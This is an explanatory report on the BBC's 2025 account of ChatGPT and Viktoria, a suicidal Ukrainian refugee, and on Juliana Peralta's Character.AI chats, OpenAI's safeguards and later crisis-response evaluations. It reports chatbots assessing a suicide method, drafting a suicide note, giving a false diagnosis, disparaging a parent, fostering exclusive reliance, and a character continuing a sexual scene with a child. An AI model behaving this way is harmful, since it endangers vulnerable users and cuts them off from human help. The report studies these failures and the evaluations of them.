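# The BBC's 2025 report on ChatGPT and Viktoria, a suicidal Ukrainian refugee

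## What did the BBC report in November 2025?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers messages in conversational language. The American company OpenAI released it in 2022, and by October 2025 more than 800 million people were using it every week, according to Platformer.

On 6 November 2025 the BBC reported that ChatGPT had assessed a suicide method and drafted a suicide note for Viktoria, a 20-year-old Ukrainian living in Poland. She did not act on what it wrote, and she later received psychiatric care. The BBC had looked into several cases of harm involving chatbots. The other case it described at length was the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had confided in characters on a different service, Character.AI. Readers who are struggling or worried about someone else can find free, confidential help through findahelpline.com.

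### Viktoria and ChatGPT

Viktoria was 17 when she and her mother, Svitlana, moved to Poland after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She missed her friends, and at one point was so homesick that she built a scale model of the family's old flat. During the summer of 2025 she relied more and more on ChatGPT, writing to it in Russian for up to six hours a day. Her mental health kept getting worse, and she went into hospital and lost her job. She left hospital without seeing a psychiatrist, according to dev.ua's *ChatGPT gave suicide advice to a Ukrainian refugee*, a Ukrainian account of the BBC's story. In July she started discussing suicide with the chatbot.

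The most serious of the replies the BBC published came when Viktoria asked about a suicide method. ChatGPT evaluated it, listing points for and against. After Viktoria said she did not want to leave a suicide note, ChatGPT gave her a reason to reconsider and then wrote a short one in her name.

A common explanation for replies like these is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when this is harmful. Sycophancy explains the first reply fairly well but the note poorly, because in the note ChatGPT went against what Viktoria had just said she wanted.

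ChatGPT also gave her a diagnosis, attributing her suicidal thoughts to a brain malfunction. It described the supposed state of her dopamine and serotonin systems, chemical signalling systems that psychiatric drugs act on. Nobody can determine such things from a written conversation. The claim was medically false, and it may also have been harmful because it presented a possibly temporary crisis as a physical defect.

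ChatGPT did not suggest that Viktoria talk to her mother, and it described in disparaging terms how Svitlana would react to Viktoria's death. It asked her to keep writing. It told her in one message that it was with her, and in another that she could write to it if she did not want to contact anyone in person.

Taken alone, that last message might seem kind. A helpline volunteer also tries to keep a caller talking, but can bring in someone who is able to act. In the conversations that the BBC saw, ChatGPT did not refer Viktoria to a helpline, give her an emergency number or advise her to see a professional. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published ten days before the BBC's report, explains that the company trains its models to make such referrals.

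The chatbot's replies were inconsistent. At one point it wrote that it must not and would not describe methods of suicide. Elsewhere it proposed a bleak plan for staying alive, a passive existence without purpose or pressure, and then treated the decision whether to live as Viktoria's alone. So some safeguard (any training, filter, product feature or human review meant to stop a chatbot from harming a user) was probably at work, but it failed.

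The BBC obtained transcripts of some of the conversations and published translated extracts. Viktoria chatted with ChatGPT for up to six hours a day over a summer, so readers cannot tell from a handful of lines how many replies were sound, or what she had written just before each of the bad ones. The missing crisis referral is the finding most affected by this gap, because ChatGPT could have given one in a conversation that the journalists never saw. Translation is a smaller worry, since it can change the tone of a remark about someone's mother but not whether a text is a suicide note.

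The BBC also did not name the AI model that produced ChatGPT's replies. Several were in use during 2025, and OpenAI kept changing them, so outsiders cannot test how the same model responds to the same messages. There is less reason to doubt that the replies are genuine, because OpenAI's support staff told Svitlana they were unacceptable and broke the company's safety standards.

Dennis Ougrin, professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, read the transcripts for the BBC and considered the messages harmful and dangerous. He thought parts of them seemed to suggest to a young person a good way of ending her life. This was worse, in his view, because false information may do more damage when it comes from a source the reader trusts and sees almost as a friend. Ougrin also saw signs that ChatGPT was encouraging an exclusive relationship that pushed aside family and other support.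 Such support helps protect young people from suicidal ideation (thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent). Because Ougrin's opinion is based on the transcripts, it is better evidence of what such messages tend to do than of how they affected Viktoria.

Viktoria told the BBC that reading the messages had an instant effect on her, deepening her distress and increasing the risk that she would act on her suicidal thoughts. She was already ill, out of work and without a psychiatrist, so no one can isolate the chatbot's effect. But she is the only witness to her state of mind, and what happened next is consistent with her account. She showed the messages to her mother, Svitlana, who was furious and said the chatbot had belittled her daughter as a person. Viktoria then agreed to see a psychiatrist. She says her health has improved and that she is grateful to her Polish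 friends for their support. In the extracts, ChatGPT had failed to suggest that she turn to her mother, a doctor or her friends for help.

### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

ChatGPT is a general assistant, while Character.AI offers role-play. Its users talk to "characters" that run on the company's AI model and were mostly created by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021.

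Juliana, an honour-roll student who loved art, downloaded the app in August 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. The BBC reported that her conversations with several characters began innocently and turned sexual, and that one character continued a sexual scene after she told it to stop. She died by suicide in November 2023. Her family learned only in 2025 that she had been telling a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts.

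The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) draws on 300 pages of Juliana's chats, far more than the BBC published. They were with a character called Hero, which a user had modelled on a video game figure. When Juliana said she was lonely, Hero offered sympathy and promised loyalty. When she wrote about suicide, it kept the same upbeat tone, asked her to stop thinking of such solutions, and said they would work through it together. But it also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to see the therapist her mother had booked. Juliana died about a week before the appointment.

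Although these transcripts show Hero advising Juliana to see a therapist, her parents' lawsuit alleges that it kept drawing her back to the app, implicitly and explicitly, until she no longer felt able to confide in family, friends, teachers or counsellors. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, said, "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization." In her view, the advice to see a therapist was sound but badly inadequate, because Juliana was speaking of suicide almost daily and the conversation continued. Character.AI had no automatic notice directing such users to a helpline until October 2024, eleven months after Juliana's death. The company announced that feature one day after another mother, Megan Garcia of Florida, sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

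Montoya and Juliana's father, William Peralta, sued in September 2025. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) named Character.AI, both its founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet as defendants, and argued that the product was defective by design. They said the characters used emojis, typing errors and emotional language to pass for human and make children dependent, had sexually explicit conversations with Juliana, and offered her no help when she disclosed her plans. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) describes similar allegations in a second Colorado suit, also over a 13-year-old. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion. It replied that it had never had a role in designing or managing the company's AI.

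In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Peralta family's suit was among them, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), so no jury heard the family's claims. The terms are confidential, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. The parties did not tell the Colorado judges that they had signed until the end of July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026), and one agreement on behalf of a minor still needed a court's approval. The allegations about Juliana's death therefore remain unproven,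 except for what the transcripts establish.

When the BBC published its report, Character.AI had already decided to bar children from its main product, open-ended chats with characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end these chats for users under 18 by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce age checks. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would carry this out and how a sudden cut-off would affect young users who had grown dependent on their characters.

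A year later, on 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which an American court supervises a failing company's reorganisation or sale. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Character.AI blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy but did not say how much of the trouble came from the lawsuits.

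The sale also raised the question of who would own these conversations. The first bidder for the app and its user data was a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and the judge made Character.AI disclose that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, they argued that the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

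Smirks and Pangs still won the auction, with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). An affiliate of Disney is paying another $20 million to license some of the intellectual property and acquire certain legal claims. The buyer intends to keep the service running and will receive adults' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. That exclusion can protect only children whom Character.AI has identified as under 18, and the company announced its age-checking system nearly two years after Juliana's death. Both deals still need the court's approval, which it will consider at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026.

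The BBC's report pairs two quite different cases. Viktoria was an adult using a general assistant, and the harm came mainly from what ChatGPT wrote about suicide. Juliana was a child using a role-play app whose characters sent her sexual messages. When she said she was suicidal, nothing in the app brought in an adult. An effective ban on under-18s would have kept Juliana away from the characters but would not have helped Viktoria.

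The outcomes also do not measure how bad the chatbots' replies were. Viktoria recovered, although in the extracts ChatGPT never suggested that she turn to her mother or see a doctor. Juliana died even though Hero had recommended that she confide in people and keep her appointment. In both cases, the user told a chatbot things that her family did not know, and no person was reading the messages. "There was nobody there to hear her," Montoya said of her daughter.

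### How many users are in distress?

To show that Viktoria was not alone, the BBC reported that 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users appeared to be expressing suicidal thoughts and 80,000 might be experiencing mania or psychosis. Both figures come from OpenAI's post of 27 October 2025, which gave percentages of users and of messages. Multiplying the user percentages by 800 million gives the headcounts.

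| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The arithmetic behind the BBC's first figure is correct, but its second figure, 80,000, is too low by a factor of seven. It equals 0.01% of 800 million users, but 0.01% is the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user may send hundreds of messages in a week and show such signs in two or three of them, so the share of messages will usually be much smaller than the share of users. Platformer used the share of users and arrived at 560,000. It is unclear whether the BBC has since corrected its figure.

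The 0.15% covers only users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suicidal ideation is a wider category, and OpenAI gave no share of users for it, only the 0.05% of messages with explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent. The number of people who tell ChatGPT in a given week that they have thought about suicide is therefore probably above 1.2 million. The rows of the table cannot be added together, because one person can appear in more than one. Someone in Viktoria's position that July might well have appeared both in the row for suicidal planning or intent and in the row for emotional reliance, which means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

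OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially. When the cases being counted are rare, even a small error rate can distort the total, as doctors find when they screen for a rare disease. If, for illustration, an automated system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, two thirds of the reported total. A system that missed veiled or indirect messages would undercount. OpenAI acknowledged that it tolerates some false positives in order to catch enough of the real cases, but it published no error rates, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

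Later reports have reused the 0.15% figure. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. That calculation assumes the share had stayed the same for ten months, even though both the models and their users had changed.

These numbers count users who showed signs of distress, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Many of them may have received a helpline number and a sensible reply. Nobody can tell from the percentages how many received replies like those Viktoria received.

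## How did OpenAI respond, and which safeguards had failed?

OpenAI told Viktoria's mother that the messages were unacceptable, but it has never publicly explained why ChatGPT wrote them. Any account of which safeguards failed must therefore be inferred from the published extracts and what OpenAI has written about ChatGPT in general.

### The complaint

After Svitlana complained in July 2025, OpenAI's support team promised an "urgent safety review" that might take several days or weeks, according to the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*. Four months later the family had received no findings, and OpenAI did not answer the BBC's questions about what the investigation had shown. English- and Ukrainian-language coverage up to December 2026 mentions no later disclosure, though OpenAI may have written to the family privately.

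OpenAI told the BBC that the messages were heartbreaking and came from "an earlier version of ChatGPT". It said that in October it had improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress and expanded referrals to professional help. This suggests the problem was in a model OpenAI had already replaced, but nobody can check that without the findings. The fault may also have been in the filters around the model, which a new model would not fix.

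OpenAI also did not name the version of ChatGPT that Viktoria had used. Her July chats probably ran on GPT-4o, because its successor, GPT-5, became ChatGPT's default model (the one it uses unless the user chooses another) only in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. Some of the chats may have run on a smaller, weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini. From May 2025, ChatGPT switched free users to that model once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance, and someone writing for up to six hours a day on a free account would probably have reached that limit. Paying users could choose among several models. The BBC did not report which kind of account Viktoria had.

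The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, got a poorer response than Svitlana when it complained to OpenAI that autumn. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of the web form that OpenAI provides for European users to report content. Researchers opened an account as an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders, and the next day they reported the 20 most harmful replies. OpenAI answered one report over the following two weeks. Its answer did not identify the reply in question, address the harmful content or offer any next step.

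The test was small, and all 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI's staff may have treated them as a single matter. The researchers also got some of the replies by telling ChatGPT that they were for a presentation, which makes those replies less alarming than the ones Viktoria received. But a month after becoming the default model, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note for the supposed 13-year-old. CCDH, like Svitlana, never learned what OpenAI had found or changed.

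Official reporting does not help much either. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires OpenAI to publish yearly figures on the reports it receives. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts these reports by the type of violation alleged, so nobody can follow a single complaint through the data. OpenAI received no orders from national authorities under the law in 2025, so no Polish regulator used it that year to demand information about Viktoria's case.

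Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the European Commission moved ChatGPT into the Digital Services Act's strictest tier in August 2026, bringing closer scrutiny. Ordinary users still have limited ways to complain. According to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* (October 2026), European users can contact support by telephone or through an AI chat window.

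### The safeguards around ChatGPT in July 2025

OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, within weeks of Svitlana's complaint. It presented them as layers, each meant to catch what another misses.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the person toward help. This worked some of the time with Viktoria, as when ChatGPT refused in one message to describe methods of suicide. It failed when ChatGPT assessed a method and again when it drafted a suicide note. The replies themselves show both failures, but not why the training failed.

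Training also governs crisis referral, which means directing a user to a helpline, emergency service or mental health professional. ChatGPT was supposed to send Americans to the 988 crisis line, Britons to Samaritans and everyone else, including a user in Poland, to findahelpline.com. OpenAI built these referrals into the model's behaviour, so whatever weakens the training is likely to weaken them too. The BBC found no referrals in the conversations it saw, but only OpenAI has the full logs.

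OpenAI also used classifiers, which are automated systems, separate from the model, that label messages, for example as showing suicide risk, so that the company can block or review them. It used them to block replies that went against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who had not logged in. Viktoria was 20, so she would not have qualified for the protection given to minors. The replies that the BBC published got past whatever classifiers were running. We can't tell how many others the classifiers stopped, because a blocked reply leaves no harmful text for a journalist to find. Published extracts therefore make a filter look worse than it is. That does not excuse the misses, which included a direct assessment of a suicide method.

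OpenAI also listed break reminders, but these could not have helped in July because they began on 4 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). During a long session, a small window shows a message that the user has been chatting for a while, with a question about whether it is a good time for a break. One of its two buttons continues the chat. A reminder might have shortened some of Viktoria's sessions, but it does not change what the chatbot writes.

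When OpenAI's systems detected a user planning to harm other people, a small team read the conversation and could ban the account or alert the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing the privacy of the chats, and it described no human review for adults at risk of suicide. So once the training and the classifiers had both failed, probably nobody at OpenAI could have noticed.

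### Why they may have failed

In the same August post, OpenAI admitted two weaknesses. One was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but break its rules many messages later. This is probably because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate messages can shift it away from its trained behaviour.

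The weakness that OpenAI described in long conversations could explain why ChatGPT refused Viktoria at times but also sent replies that no safeguard should have let through. She wrote to it for six hours a day, but that could mean one very long conversation or dozens of short ones. The BBC's extracts also don't show when the messages were sent or where they appeared in a conversation. If the refusals came early and the worst replies late, that would support OpenAI's explanation, but if they alternated, the model was unreliable on this subject at any length.

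In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when a user expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. ChatGPT could therefore have missed earlier warning signs if someone in Viktoria's position started a new chat.

The other weakness OpenAI admitted was that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe content was and let it through. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds at which they block a reply. If the classifiers were checking Viktoria's chats, some failure of this kind must have happened, since the replies reached her. She was writing in Russian, which may have made detection harder, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it did.

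Neither weakness explains why the model produced such replies. Sycophancy is one possible explanation, and OpenAI had a serious problem with it that spring. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated users' doubts, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Viktoria had been confiding in ChatGPT since about the start of the year, so she may well have used that version, but OpenAI had withdrawn it more than two months before the July messages.

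GPT-4o's sycophancy predated the update. According to *OpenAI Decides to Permanently Disable Its Popular Artificial Intelligence Model ChatGPT-4o*, the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI had trained the model on millions of comparisons between replies, giving priority to those users preferred. Because people tend to like agreement, a model trained this way can learn to go along with a despairing user, and withdrawing one update does not undo that. Sycophancy may therefore have contributed to the July replies, though probably less to the note than to the rest.

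Emotional reliance would have contributed less directly. It keeps the user in the long conversations where safeguards are weakest and makes them more likely to trust harmful replies, though it does not cause the model to write them. In early August 2025 OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. In late October it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, so this had not been a standard test for GPT-4o.

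OpenAI says it does not design ChatGPT to hold people's attention. In the same August post, it wrote that it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. By that measure, Viktoria's use of ChatGPT in the worst weeks of her illness would have counted as evidence that it was useful to her.

### How OpenAI changed the models

OpenAI's first large change was routing, which means passing a message to a different model from the one the user selected. The company announced the plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When a system detected signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the company's tests, such models had followed safety rules more consistently.

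By the end of that month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025) that the switch is temporary and applies to individual messages. Someone chatting with GPT-4o could therefore get one answer from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to recognise distress better, calm the conversation and point users to crisis resources. This was presumably the improvement the company cited to the BBC. According to OpenAI, the updated model handled sensitive messages as well as the reasoning model did, so ChatGPT began routing those messages to it from other fast models, and users got help sooner.

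If this routing had existed in July, it would probably have moved Viktoria's most explicit messages to a newer model. But routing depends on detection, so it has the same weakness as the classifiers. If the system rates a message as less serious than it is, the original model answers it.

OpenAI took longer to remove GPT-4o. It withdrew the model when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, but some paying customers missed its warmth, so the company brought it back for them. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered the qualities people had liked and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention safety as a reason. Developers can still build GPT-4o into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

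More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o, Nasha Niva reported. A 42-year-old user in Arizona credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt. The Human Line Project, an advocacy group, had collected about 300 cases in which it believed the model had caused delusions or psychosis. Both could be true, because a warm, persuasive chatbot can help some people and harm others. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's default model several times. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats have run on versions of GPT-6 since October 2026.

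OpenAI addressed the problem of separate chats on 14 May 2026, when it described "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. If the user later opens a new chat and asks for something that looks harmless on its own, ChatGPT can use the notes to respond more cautiously. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes.

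Summaries like these would have helped if Viktoria had disclosed her suicidal thoughts in one chat and asked an ambiguous question in another. But in the exchanges the BBC published, she was clearly talking about suicide, and ChatGPT did not need a summary of an earlier chat to recognize that.

### Would Trusted Contact have reached Viktoria?

A week before the safety summaries, OpenAI had introduced a feature that could bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the steps:

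1. An adult user chooses one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation and must accept it within a week.
2. An automated system watches the user's conversations for talk of suicide that indicates a serious safety concern.
3. If the system flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
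4. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers judge the concern serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message. It states that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It includes nothing from the chat itself.

The contact then has to act, and OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask directly about suicide, listen without judgement, help the person find support and call emergency services if the danger is immediate. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

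None of this existed in July 2025. If it had, Viktoria would have been old enough to use it, but she would have had to enrol beforehand and might never have heard of it. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT had not told the reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account received no prompt either. When they asked ChatGPT's voice assistant, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice chats and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers.

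OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest enrolling when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Viktoria would then have received the suggestion from the same chatbot that was disparaging her mother, the person she might most naturally have chosen.

Suppose Viktoria had named Svitlana months earlier. Her messages in July were explicit enough that the system would probably have flagged them, unless it made the same mistake as the classifiers. Svitlana would then have learned that her daughter was in danger before Viktoria showed her the chats. This would probably have helped, since Viktoria agreed to see a psychiatrist after her mother found out. But the message would not have included what ChatGPT had been writing, so Svitlana would not have known that the chatbot was adding to the danger.

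The feature's weak point is enrolment. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, told NPR that members of its peer support groups had asked for a feature like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Those members already knew the value of reaching out, but Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She noted that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

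Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency. For Viktoria, that would have meant offering it around the beginning of 2025, when she was lonely and homesick and had just started telling ChatGPT about her worries.

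## Do newer chatbots respond better to suicidal users?

Trusted Contact helps only once a conversation has become dangerous, so the chatbot's own replies matter first. OpenAI told the BBC that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users in October 2025, and tests published since then largely support that claim. Newer models rarely encourage suicide and usually point the user to human help. They do worse when a suicidal user asks for help with writing. The main tests are also far shorter than Viktoria's summer of conversations with ChatGPT.

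### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI based its claim partly on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored the October version of GPT-5 as compliant with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of them, up from 77% for the August version. In a separate comparison with a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

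Only the clinicians' comparison includes the model Viktoria probably used. OpenAI didn't publish the failure rate of either model in that comparison, so the drop could have been, for example, from 40% to 19% or from 10% to 5%.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, because an easy test would leave no room to measure progress. These rates, including the 9% failure rate, therefore don't show how often ChatGPT mishandles suicidal users in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in real traffic, but it did not say how common they had been.

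OpenAI also defined success by writing the guides to good and bad replies, which it asked outside clinicians to review and then used to grade its models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives further results (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests). For these results, language models checked only whether a reply broke company policy. On requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. This is a less demanding standard than good care, since a bland reply that does little for the person could pass.

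The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Random ratings would agree half the time, so these ratings reflect some real expert judgement but leave a lot of room for dispute. Any given psychiatrist might not approve of 91% of the replies from a model that scored 91%. Still, random disagreement tends to obscure the difference between two models, so it is unlikely to explain a 52% improvement. It would be a bigger problem if the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and OpenAI did not state whether they did.

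It also did not state which languages it tested. The clinicians in its network have practised in 60 countries, but that does not show how well the chatbot responds in Russian, the language Viktoria used.

In October, OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but its May 2026 results make that figure look less reassuring. OpenAI found that further training improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations where the risk of suicide or self-harm became clear only gradually. Across separate chats, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

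The company gave no starting rates, but a success rate that rose by half must have started at two thirds or less. The model must therefore have failed in at least a third of these long conversations before the update. This need not contradict the 95% figure, because OpenAI illustrated the October result with conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, whereas the May tests included requests that were dangerous only in light of earlier messages.

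### Transluce's evaluation

The broadest outside test came from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases.

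Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including Crisis Text Line and Harvard Medical School. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effects of the others, such as writing fiction about suicide with someone who may be at risk, are less clear.

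Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write creatively about suicide when details suggested that the user might be the subject. Transluce found only a few remaining cases of practical help with preparing for death, but these included farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support but still supply the text. This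 was an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it without such advice.

Creative writing about suicide is hard to police because novelists and bereaved people have good reasons to do it, so refusing every request would be a poor solution. But the problem also occurs outside simulations. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shared suicide fiction that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. ChatGPT had similarly described how Svitlana would respond to her daughter's death.

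Most researchers test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, while most of the public uses an app. Transluce compared the two with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer, so API tests are a useful guide to what the public sees. However, the comparison did not cover GPT-4o, which is important for Viktoria's case. OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT, so Transluce could test it only through the API, and it may have behaved differently in the app.

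Transluce depended on the companies for data as well as access. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent it anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. It signed legal agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind, and published a template of the agreements. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received no money directly from AI developers and reported that it had carried out no paid evaluations.

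Transluce disclosed its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations written by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's incentive to be lenient in the hope of getting access again. That is a fair concern about any group that relies on privileged access. Transluce did, however, release its transcripts, scoring rules and judges' results, so sceptics can check its work. The finding that newer chatbots improved across several companies is also safer to rely on than a narrow lead for any one company.

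### DistressBench

A chatbot's reply can avoid every obvious harm and still do little to help. *DistressBench* (2026) measured how much of what clinicians wanted appeared in chatbots' replies. Rein, Oathout and colleagues did the work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. Of these, 299 were a single message, and nearly all the rest had three. For each conversation, a clinician revised and expanded an AI-drafted list of things a good reply should do, and weighted each item by importance. Three AI judges then marked replies from 25 models. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

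The median model met 71.4% of the weighted requirements, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models scored between 72.7% and 76.4%. Meta's models took the top three places, led by Muse Spark 1.2 with 88.4%. Meta's results need scrutiny because the company bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025 and one of the judges was a Meta model, but Rein and colleagues found no sign that this judge favoured Meta's models. Reply length mattered more. Muse Spark's replies were more than twice as long as the typical model's, and adjusting statistically for length moved it from first to seventh.

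Models were much better at avoiding harmful content than at actively helping. The median model met 94.5% of the requirements about avoiding such content, but 70.3% of those about crisis resources and 46.0% of those about calming the situation. Scores were almost the same for users who were thinking about suicide and users who were already acting on those thoughts, although the second group needs a more urgent response.

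The study's best-known figure is that 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis lacked at least one resource step that the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 94.5% offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which works out at roughly 2% of all the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis. Nix (2026) misread the figure in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reporting for TIME that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

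A generic phone number is still a weak form of help. Rein and colleagues cite a study by Bentley and colleagues in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

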